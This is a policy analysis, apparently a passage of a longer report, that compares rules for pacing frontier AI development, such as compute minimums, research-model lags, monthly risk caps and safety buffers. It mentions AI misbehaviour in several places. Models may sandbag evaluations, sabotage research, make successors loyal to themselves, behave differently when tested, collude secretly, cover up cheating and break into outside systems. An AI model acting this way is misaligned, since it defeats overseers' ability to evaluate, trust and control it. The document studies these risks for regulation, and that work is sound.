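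According to the AI Futures Project, a constant limit of this kind adds most of its time at relatively low capability levels. Gan's equations produce the same pattern. He sets capability research at 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent, so that the takeoff period ends 12 months later, in month 30. Capability then reaches its halfway point in month 26.2 instead of 15.1. Only about 0.9 of the 12 extra months fall in the more dangerous upper half, because by then the company's compute has had 11 more months to grow.

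The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the takeoff period, but time with weaker systems costs less in state hazard.

To enforce the rule, auditors would need enough access to check how the company uses its compute. The government would also test the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum shares if progress remained too fast. A company might train its models to underperform on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

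Minimum shares suit the rate-race view best because they change both rates and can stay in place for years. At any given date and capability level, Gan's version slows capability research by a factor of about 2.5, while five times as much safety compute speeds up safety learning by a factor of about 1.6. In the earlier hypothetical race, the same proportional changes would cut R's yearly rise from 15 to about 6 and increase S's from 10 to about 16, so safety would pull ahead without a pause.

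### A lag on the models used for AI research

Another way to slow progress is to limit how much AI helps with AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. Customers could have newer models, so the public would often see a system before companies used it to speed up research on its successor.

The slowdown is greatest when capability has recently risen fastest. In Gan's scenario, research with the final system is ten times as fast as with the first, given the same compute, so a research model that trails the frontier by half the capability range works at about a third of the frontier model's speed.

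A nine-month lag delays the end of Gan's takeoff period by only about seven and a half months. Delaying it by a full year takes a 21-month lag. With that lag, about 4.7 of the 12 extra months fall in the upper half of the capability range, five times as many as under the compute minimums. The lag therefore does more than the minimums to slow the part of takeoff that most worries the AI Futures Project, but it also leaves people exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

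Auditors have to know which model a company is using and whether a task counts as AI research. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. But a company could label other AI research as exempt to use its newest model, so the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit.

The lag also delays the point at which an AI system used for research could sabotage that research or make the next model loyal to itself. Gan's figures don't count this benefit. On the rate-race view, the lag is attractive because it has the most effect when capability would otherwise rise fastest, though it adds nothing to safety research by itself. On the threshold view, it is useful if the bar is still ahead and safety researchers can use newer models than capability researchers can.

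### A monthly cap on risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk itself, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, if a government can run it competently. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group acknowledges that 1 percent is enormously high. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and a 1 percent monthly cap is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

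A cap adds time only when a company would otherwise exceed it. At full speed in Gan's scenario, that happens from month 13.1, so the delay comes late. Once the cap applies, the permitted pace is

[c × e^S − h(C)] ÷ k(C),

where c is the cap. More safety knowledge permits faster progress, and greater state hazard permits less. If state hazard alone exceeds the cap, even stopping won't bring the company below it. The company must then withdraw the system or add protection.

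The AI Futures Project values this flexibility. A company that catches a model trying to influence its successor should take that model out of use, which a slowdown alone doesn't require. A risk cap would also reward companies for agreeing to use safer designs, even if those designs were ten times less efficient.

This rule can work whether safety is a fixed bar or a continuing race. If it is a fixed bar, restrictions ease once researchers clear it. In a continuing race, restrictions tighten again whenever safety falls behind, and nobody has to predict when that will happen. But the rule depends on a number that assessors can only estimate, and they would need access like an employee's even to do that. Whether a government can promise such a cap in advance is a separate question that belongs with the choice of a safety buffer.

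### When safety research is weak

Gan tests how these rules perform if safety research produces no useful knowledge. In that case, the compute minimums raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the model lag, at its 21-month setting, raises it by 16.8. This ranking follows from the accounting identity, because extra months without new knowledge only add exposure, and the lag puts more of those months where state hazard is high.

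The table shows how much each rule changes risk, in percentage points, from 75 percent at full speed. Every rule uses a year of delay except the safety minimum, which moves compute from customers to safety research without changing capability research.

| Rule | Research useless | Productivity a quarter of Gan's fitted value | Fitted productivity | Fitted productivity, danger continues after takeoff |
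|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, all compute to customers | −3.6 | −6.4 | −12.3 | −11.8 |
| Compute minimums | +5.4 | −15.3 | −58.6 | −64.3 |
| Model lag | +16.8 | +12.1 | −6.8 | −29.8 |
| Risk cap | – | +24.5 | −10.5 | −52.3 |
| Safety minimum only | 0 | −7.4 | −29.1 | −32.9 |

The stop lowers risk slightly even when research is useless, because a compute overhang allows capability to catch up faster. The risk cap has no figure for useless research because a company under the cap would never finish the takeoff period. Its capability would approach the level at which state hazard alone equals the cap and stay near that level indefinitely. Hazard would keep accumulating, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of permanent stagnation.

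When research is productive, the compute minimums lower risk far more than the lag, although both delay the end of takeoff by a year. The main difference is that the minimums also raise safety research's share of compute to a quarter, while the lag leaves it at 5 percent. Moving compute to safety research without slowing down lowers risk by 29.1 points, over four times as much as the lag. A regulator who slows a company without redirecting its compute may therefore miss the larger benefit.

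The last column is closer to a rate race, because the danger outlasts the takeoff period. The late delays from the lag and the risk cap are therefore worth much more, as late pauses are.

Gan and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree about late delay partly because they treat safety research differently. Gan's basic scenario holds the productivity of safety research constant, while the AI Futures Project expects stronger AI systems to make that research more productive in the late months. In Gan's test, if productivity triples over the takeoff period, the risk cap lowers risk by 65.0 points, slightly more than the 63.2 points for compute minimums. The reduction from the lag rises to 18.9 points.

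Across the ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tests, compute minimums always lower risk, by 15 to 71 points. The cap's effect ranges from raising risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. Someone unsure how productive safety research is should therefore prefer the minimums. But Gan chose each rule's settings for comparison and didn't look for the best design of each rule. His cap, for example, only slows development and moves the freed compute into safety research, while the AI Futures Project would also expect companies to withdraw models and adopt safer designs.

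### Telling safety research from capability research

Compute minimums work only if the compute reserved for safety mostly produces safety. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. A company also knows much more about its experiments than a regulator does, so it can describe mixed work as safety research.

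The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the 25 percent of compute used for safety research advances capability as much as another 5 percent used for capability research would. By Gan's equations, if 5 percent of compute goes to capability research and safety research doesn't advance capability at all, the takeoff period ends about 15 months late. The delay falls to about 10 months if a fifth of the safety compute in effect advances capability, 6 months if half of it does, and 3 months if all of it does.

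When some safety compute also advances capability, a regulator who knows the size of this leak can offset it by allowing less capability research. Gan tests a case in which a fifth of safety compute advances capability, and resets each rule so that it still uses a year. The compute minimums lower risk by the same 58.6 points as before. The risk cap, which had lowered risk by 10.5 points, now raises it by 23.9, because the company responds to the cap by moving compute into safety research that also advances capability. An unknown leak is harder to offset, because the regulator learns its size only after progress turns out faster than planned.

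The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing publication of the research companies do with their safety compute, instead of judging each project. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and then have to share the results with competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work.

Publication can make safety research less useful, though, because a company that has to release all the code may keep its newest methods out of the experiments. Its safety researchers will then study systems unlike the ones that matter. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it advanced capability. Companies would publish all results by default, but could withhold pre-approved kinds of code, such as code that reveals a model's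 architecture. They could request further exceptions from auditors, who would have full access to the records. If this advanced safety without advancing capability much, the minimum could rise to 25 percent.

The group also thinks a version without publication is competitive. Auditors would judge whether the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using the findings in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This would protect trade secrets but bring back the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

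### Ways round the rules

A company can obey a limit on how it divides its compute and still advance faster than the regulator intended. It could sell computing services to an outside firm that uses them to generate training data, then buy that data. The compute would count as serving customers even though it helped train the company's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or records of customer use. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to check compliance if penalties were harsh, but it would still prefer auditors inside the company.

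Another weakness of percentage limits is that a company can offset a smaller share by acquiring more compute. Gan mentions this, though his model assumes compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule. Under his 7.7 percent limit, a company would need about 6.5 times as much total compute to restore the amount it originally used for capability research. That is a large investment, but compute in his scenario grows that much in about 16 months anyway. An absolute limit on compute for capability research would prevent this, but the regulator would then need to track the company's total use, including in rented data centres.

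A risk cap avoids some of these loopholes, since assessors can count any activity that raises risk, whatever the company calls it. But the company can pressure the assessors instead. The AI Futures Project also worries that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Compute rules apply equally to every frontier company, and a secret exemption from them is easier to expose.

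## Deciding how large a safety buffer to keep

A safety buffer is safety knowledge beyond the level estimated to be necessary. On the threshold view, people may have misjudged where the bar lies, so the buffer has to be as large as the likely error. In a rate race, safety can start to fall behind at any time, so the buffer has to last until people notice and stop. A buffer large enough for one purpose can be far too small for the other.

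### A buffer against a misjudged bar

The figures here and in the next subsection are invented. As before, S\* is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 140, S is 40 today, and safety research adds 10 units a year. Reaching the central estimate of 100 takes six years and gives only an even chance of clearing the bar. To be 95 percent sure, S must reach 60 + 0.95 × 80 = 136, which takes 9.6 years and gives a buffer of 36 units above the central estimate.

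Each extra percentage point of confidence takes about a month, because every value in the range is equally likely and the range stops at 140. A bell curve with the same average and spread has no upper limit, so the last few percentage points require increasingly large additions to the buffer. With the bell curve, it takes 138 units to be 95 percent sure, 154 to be 99 percent sure and 171 to be 99.9 percent sure.

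Better information can replace part of the buffer. If tests showed that S\* lies between 80 and 120, reaching 95 percent confidence would take only 118 units and 1.8 fewer years. It would then be worth using up to 1.8 years of research time on those tests, even if they did not otherwise improve safety.

The right level of confidence also depends on the danger of waiting. Dangerous capability arrives in year 4, when S is 80, so reaching 136 requires a pause of 5.6 years. With a waiting hazard of 2 percent a month, the best pause is about 26 months, which ends with S just above 100 and almost no buffer. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the best pause lasts the full six years and leaves a buffer of 40, because each month of waiting adds slightly more than one percentage point to the chance of clearing the bar and loses at most one. A modest change in the waiting hazard can therefore affect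 the size of the buffer more than uncertainty about the bar does.

### A buffer for the time it takes to stop

In a rate race, the buffer a developer needs is

(safety lost on the requirement per year) × (years needed to notice and stop).

If the safety surplus shrinks by 5 units a year and stopping takes a year, a buffer of 5 units is enough, provided the developer begins stopping while it still has all 5. With a surplus of 20, it can continue for three years before it has to begin stopping, although the surplus would last four. Once capability stops growing, S rises by 10 units a year while R stays the same, so the developer can rebuild the buffer in six months.

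If everything runs five times faster, perhaps because AI does most of the research, R rises by 75 units a year and S by 50. Safety then loses 25 units a year, so the buffer has to be 25 units. If only capability research speeds up, safety loses 65 units a year. Both cases assume that stopping still takes a year, because people still have to confirm the warning, agree on a response and carry it out. A developer that could stop in about ten weeks would again need a buffer of only 5 units, even if everything ran five times faster.

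More frequent tests also shorten the delay. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for developers of the most advanced models to run light evaluations at set trigger points, such as a date or an amount of training compute. At the fivefold pace, testing every month instead of every six months could reveal a shortfall five months earlier, equivalent to about 10 units of buffer.

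The buffer also has to cover any loss of old knowledge. If a developer has 100 units of safety knowledge and a tenth of it stops working each year, safety falls by another 10 units a year, and the buffer has to grow from 5 to 15. A developer who is in a race and also unsure how much safety is required today needs a still larger buffer to cover that error.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

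Another uncertainty for a regulator is how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan asks what the regulator can still promise. One promise is that the combined hazard from three frontier companies never exceeds 0.0492 a month. The other is that no capability milestone arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator has to choose the rules before it learns how productive the research is, so it can guarantee a promise only if the promise holds at every level of productivity it cannot rule out.

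The test compares the time that safety research needs with the time available:

1. The final system's unprotected state hazard is about 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. The fastest possible learning uses all compute for safety research. That is 20 times the usual share, but with diminishing returns it makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
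3. At that rate, 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months.
4. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.

The promises pass this test at the productivity Gan assumes. If research is half as productive, the halvings take 34.4 months, which is too long. The promises fail if productivity is below 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 57%, of what Gan assumes.

Below 0.57, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. The calculation gives safety research all the compute for all 30 months, so a pause, a slowdown or a different order of work cannot produce more knowledge in time. This is more compute than safety research could really get, because a company that used all its compute for safety would never build the final system. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that a workable policy exists.

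By the same arithmetic, a regulator that cannot rule out that productivity is half the assumed level would have to raise the limit to at least 0.082 a month or extend the deadline to at least 16.4 months. It could avoid this only if researchers improved their methods or developers made the final system less dangerous. Even a higher limit or a later deadline might not be enough. In Gan's simulations, a company that does nothing but slow down whenever it reaches the limit runs 25 months late at half the assumed productivity and 52 months late at a quarter.

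The break-even point of 0.57 doesn't depend on assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. It stays the same when Gan lowers that chance to 5 percent and tightens the limit in proportion, to 0.0018 a month.

### Learn, then replay

Gan also gives a policy that keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For the first 12 months of the takeoff period, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. The hazard of the system it is running starts far below the limit and falls as researchers learn.

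The company then follows the same development path it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year later. Because its compute has quadrupled, development takes only 12.5 percent of it, and the other 87.5 percent goes to safety research. No compute goes to customers until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

At the lowest workable productivity, the year of learning produces 1.96 units of safety knowledge and the replay adds 2.78. Hazard doubles when development resumes, because step hazard returns, and then climbs to the limit at the last milestone. If the company went at full speed with the same productivity, it would exceed the limit from month 12.

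The policy needs 0.69 instead of 0.57 mainly because of step hazard, the danger of reaching the final system. The break-even calculation counts only the danger of operating that system. Reaching it at full pace is equally dangerous, so the company needs to halve the risk once more, which takes 17 percent more knowledge. The replay also uses some compute for capability research, which slows learning a little. Together these raise the requirement by 21 percent. Whether some other policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69 remains an open question.

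A policy that prepares for weak research leaves a buffer if research turns out to be more productive. At the assumed productivity, this policy produces about 6.8 units, and the last milestone requires only 4.74. The surplus halves the hazard three times, so the hazard peaks at about an eighth of the limit.

A regulator can treat uncertainty about productivity the same way as uncertainty about S\*. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 times the assumed value. Learn-then-replay then has a 76 percent chance of keeping both promises. In 14 percent of cases no policy could keep them, and the other 10 percent are undecided.

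The policy depends heavily on knowledge transferring to later systems, because researchers learn so much of it from the first and weakest one. If half of that knowledge is lost over the takeoff period, research must be at least 1.07 times as productive as assumed for the policy to work. An early buffer is therefore much less reliable in a rate race caused by knowledge going out of date.

### What customers give up

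The loss to customers depends on how much evidence the regulator has about productivity. Gan compares several versions of the policy, counting services from the start of the takeoff period:

| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13 percent | all | 2 percent |
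| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 percent of compute into safety | 1.00 | 4.1 percent | 52 percent | 8 percent |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5 percent into safety | 1.08 | 4.7 percent | 51 percent | 9 percent |

The most cautious version also leaves an 8 percent risk if productivity is only 0.69. Evidence that productivity is at least 1.00 would let the regulator choose the second version and keep the promises while cutting the five-year loss by more than two thirds. But switching would give up the buffer and raise the risk at the assumed productivity from 2 percent to 8 percent.

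The five-year loss looks small because services become far more valuable later. At full speed, customers get 13.65 times as much value over five years as over two. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the cautious version would leave customers with nothing for 48 months, and the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

During thirty months without customers, the company would also have no income from its models, so it might not be able to pay for the growth in compute that Gan assumes. The replay would then take a larger share of compute, leaving less for safety. A government that wanted this policy might have to finance the company or accept a version that keeps some customers.

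### Why a monthly limit bounds total risk only loosely

At the assumed productivity, the hazard in the last version in the table exceeds the monthly limit at its worst moment. Its total risk is only a point higher than that of the version above it, because total risk depends on the hazard in every month.

If the hazard stayed at the limit of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, cumulative hazard would be 1.476 and the chance of catastrophe 77.2 percent, slightly worse than going at full speed without any limit. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard stays far below the limit for most of the period. A regulator that announces only the limit therefore guarantees very little, because the low risk comes from the learn-then-replay policy.

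A delay also increases the total risk that a monthly limit allows, because the limit applies for more months. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month, the example figure from the AI Futures Project, the total chance of catastrophe is 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30. The group derives its 1 percent as an average and expects to set the monthly maximum higher, because the early part of the takeoff period is probably safer than the end. A higher maximum would allow even more total risk.

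In a rate race with no end, any constant limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe eventually allows near-certain catastrophe. At 3 percent a month for the three companies together, the cumulative chance passes half in the 24th month. A limit that started at 3 percent and halved every year would hold the total to about 40 percent, however long the race lasted. To meet that falling limit, safety would have to gain on capability, since keeping pace would leave the monthly risk unchanged.

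Gan points out that a regulator could limit cumulative hazard directly. A total risk of 10 percent, for example, allows a cumulative hazard of 0.105, or an average of 0.0035 a month over 30 months. But a company could use up the whole allowance in one dangerous month and have none left for operating its systems, so a monthly limit as well as a total would be safer.

### How buffers fail in practice

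A safety buffer may not exist if someone has measured it wrongly. For example, anyone who counted OpenAI's monitoring as protection before METR and Redwood Research found its weaknesses would have overestimated the buffer. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of business and government systems in Australia and the United States during 2026. These break-ins show that containment failed at several companies, though not how large a buffer each company thought it had.

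Misleading test results can use up a buffer completely. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra's rate of malicious actions varied by a factor of 30 depending on how the instructions were worded. If a developer relied on a rate that was 30 times too low, and hazard rose in proportion, the developer would be short by 4.9 halvings. Learn-then-replay leaves only three at the assumed productivity, and making up the difference would take about 14 months at Gan's fastest learning rate.

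Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and they can also interfere with the evidence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, reports that during an evaluation the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated in secret, violated instructions and covered up cheating. More tests of the same kind would not have fixed the problem, because their errors would have been in the same direction.

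A company under competitive pressure may also spend its buffer. In the invented race, giving up a buffer of 5 units allows another year of development, and nothing visibly goes wrong unless the company then has to stop. A 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. In one documented case of a company loosening its own rules, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

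Some developers leave available safeguards unused. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, says that developers who control all access to a model can make it very secure against misuse by applying every available safeguard. He expects major incidents to come mostly from models whose developers skipped some of these safeguards, and from open-weight models, which are harder to protect.

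The European code makes it slightly harder for developers to reduce a safety buffer unnoticed. They have to record when, how and why they changed their safety framework. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that they also have to quantify a safety margin before releasing a model, allowing for gaps in past evaluations and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards. A company can still reduce its margin, but outsiders with access to the record can see that it did.

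### Are numerical risk limits usable?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things. Most don't yet state their limits as probabilities of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework zero percent for quantifying the risk it will tolerate, because the company refers only to "severe public safety risks". Some laws put numbers on severity, and Casper draws on such thresholds to define a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But a risk limit also needs a probability, which is much harder to supply.

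AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no comparable record. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics, but no such theory exists for AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and the essay argues that governments should not impose costly restrictions based on judgments that reasonable people can reject. It accepts that forecasting is useful on other subjects.

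Published estimates differ enough to support this objection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' estimates of a 0.3 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study in which a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Definitions explain part of the difference, since the panel counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. A regulator would still have to choose a definition and a group of experts, and those choices could decide whether a company passes.

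The way a regulator combines estimates can also determine whether a company exceeds the risk limit. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 4 percent. The average is 1.5 percent, which breaks a 1 percent limit, but the middle estimate is only half the limit. The AI Futures Project favours a weighted average, which at least lets a single alarmed assessor affect the result. The group acknowledges that METR's existing risk report contains no quantitative estimates, so its preferred system would need assessments that nobody yet produces.

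Supporters of numerical limits answer that governments already price events with little history. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that regulators cannot consistently enforce a vague term such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, because nobody has said how much uplift is meaningful.

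Numerical estimates are more usable for specific dangers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which break a cyberattack into linked events and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its limits for misuse on expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk. It also separates inputs based on outside data from those that are still guesses. Its estimates for biological risk are weaker because data are scarce and experts have not yet judged how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

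The lack of a record is therefore a much stronger objection to a limit on existential risk than to one on cyberattacks. The objection also applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's new dashboard, where a group of AI models continually estimates the chance of catastrophe. The institute says the best models now approach the accuracy of top human forecasters, but accuracy on settled questions is weak evidence of accuracy about an event that has never happened.

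A regulator that doesn't trust any estimate of existential risk can still use Gan's joint test to check whether a proposed limit and deadline are compatible. For day-to-day decisions, it could limit things that auditors can count, such as escapes from restricted environments or the hours it takes to detect one. Those limits need wide margins because auditors can count only the escapes that somebody noticed.

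## Spending a lead over rivals

A developer or country that is ahead of its rivals can pause development, spend the time on safety research, and still be ahead when it resumes, but only if the pause is shorter than the catch-up time. Catch-up time is how long its closest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

In the invented threshold problem, safety knowledge is on course to be 20 units short of the fixed bar, and researchers add 10 units a year. If the rival needs more than two years to catch up, the leader can close the gap alone and the danger is over. If the rival needs only one year, the leader closes half the gap. Only the final level of safety matters on this view, so it makes sense to save the lead until safety research is most productive. But the leader must still have its lead by then, and a rival could erase that lead overnight by stealing the leader's best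 model.

In the invented rate race, a one-year stop builds a surplus of 10 units, which shrinks by 5 a year. After two years the surplus is gone, and the leader is back where it started but without its lead. A leader with much more compute than its rival could open a new lead, but only by advancing faster, which also raises the required level of safety faster. The leader would therefore do better to use the year to change the rates, either by finding more productive safety methods or by securing an agreement that holds everyone to a slower pace.

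### How much time different plans assume

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by the political will they need and gives the time each would leave for safety work. The last two columns below apply the invented examples, assuming that the fixed bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 140 and that all the time goes into a pause that carries no risk of its own.

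| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Chance of clearing the fixed bar | Further time before safety falls behind in a rate race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate closely | 10 years | 100 percent | 20 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 38 to 63 percent | 2 to 6 years |
| C | A leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 27 to 34 percent | 4 to 18 months |

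Without a pause, the chance of clearing the bar is 25 percent, so a company that spends its whole lead under Plan C gains at most nine percentage points. Greenblatt's Plan C therefore aims for a rapid handoff, in which the company entrusts AI systems with keeping later systems safe, even if the arrangement is "janky". In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and little support from the company's leadership. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort.

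Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, but concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The plans that provide more time also need political will that may never appear.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. By that estimate, the United States acting alone could reach the bottom end of Plan B.

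### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

According to the AI Futures Project, much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If the leader stops, its rival gradually runs out of things to copy.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this as a formula. The follower's monthly progress is

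a + δ × G,

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. As the gap shrinks, so does the contribution from copying. The follower reaches a halted leader after

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

months, where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops.

A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time fit this formula if u is about 3.9, which means copying provides 80 percent of the follower's progress. The follower would draw level in six months if it kept its initial pace, but it slows down, closing about 69 percent of the gap in that time and the rest over the next six months. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, copying provides 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Gan derives these shares from the AI Futures Project's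 estimates, and nobody has measured them directly.

A leader can lengthen catch-up time by making copying harder. In the full version of Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, adds 1.3 months. The two measures may not be equally difficult, so this doesn't show that security is the better investment. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China getting the same systems shortly afterwards. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

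A leader can also spend its lead gradually. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, this takes only about 0.85 percent of the leader's compute, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But by the end the follower could catch up almost immediately, so the leader couldn't respond to a surprise.

### What a leader can achieve alone

Gan puts the global risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race through the takeoff period, and at 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research. These figures depend on an international version of the threshold assumption, in which the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone.

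If each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent. The pause makes the leader's systems safer, but the follower still goes through the dangerous period, with less safety knowledge. Two of the domestic pacing rules discussed earlier can increase the risk when a rival is racing. Even if the first country to finish ends the danger, the monthly risk cap raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the lag on research models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

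The risk depends heavily on how much of the leader's safety research the follower adopts. If it adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 94 percent in a race and 47 percent if the leader pauses, even if each country has to complete its own takeoff. A leader that takes the rate-race view and expects its rival to keep going should therefore spend its lead on safety methods that the rival can use, and publish them.

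The AI Futures Project gives further reasons for the United States to slow down first. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. Even if it doesn't, the American slowdown would leave it with weaker models to distil and steal. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but only if it noticed in time.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for spending a lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", which fits the view of safety as a continuing race. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents can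 do. He warned that within six to 12 months more capable agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. This part of his case is closer to the threshold view. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what makes AI go well or badly, so he expects safety research to be productive even before stronger systems exist.

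The AI Futures Project's estimate of catch-up time covers the first of those years but not the second. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, so he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures would lengthen the lead, but perhaps not by enough, since halving the rate of copying in Gan's scenario allows a pause of about 15 months.

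Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that even two years would be far too short. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the shortfall. Two years would close the 20-unit gap in the invented threshold problem, but only a third of a 60-unit gap.

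Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the race and look for ways to slow China down. This plan spends the lead on the chance of an agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the day before Lifland's reply, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

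### When a company will pause only if it is ahead

Under the policy that replaced its earlier commitment in February 2026, Anthropic would not pause over inadequate safeguards without a significant lead over its competitors.

The change is defensible for a single company, because a developer that stops without a lead may hand the frontier to someone less careful. But it creates a problem when several companies reason the same way. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier. If they are close together, neither has a significant lead, so under matching policies neither would pause, even if both thought their safeguards inadequate.

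Coordination between companies would solve this. It is the second of Amodei's three steps, after giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each company and before coordination between governments. The evaluators would let each company check that the other had really slowed down. But Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

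Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary by thezvi, accepts that this is sometimes true. It objects that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies race harder, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

### Racing now to have more to spend later

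If a lead can improve safety, a leader might want to race for a bigger one. In the hypothetical rate race, R and S both start at 40, and R normally rises by 15 a year and S by 10. Suppose a leader races for a year and raises R by 20 instead. It is then four months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, so it pauses for four months.

| | R after 12 months | S after 12 months | R after 16 months | S after 16 months |
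|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace throughout | 55 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Race for 12 months, then pause for 4 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |

Both paths end in the same place, but the racing leader is 10 units short at the end of the first year instead of 5. Racing is worthwhile only if safety research achieves more during the pause than it would have earlier, for instance because there are stronger systems to study. The rival must also not speed up in response. If it speeds up by the same amount, the leader gains no extra months and still has the larger shortfall.

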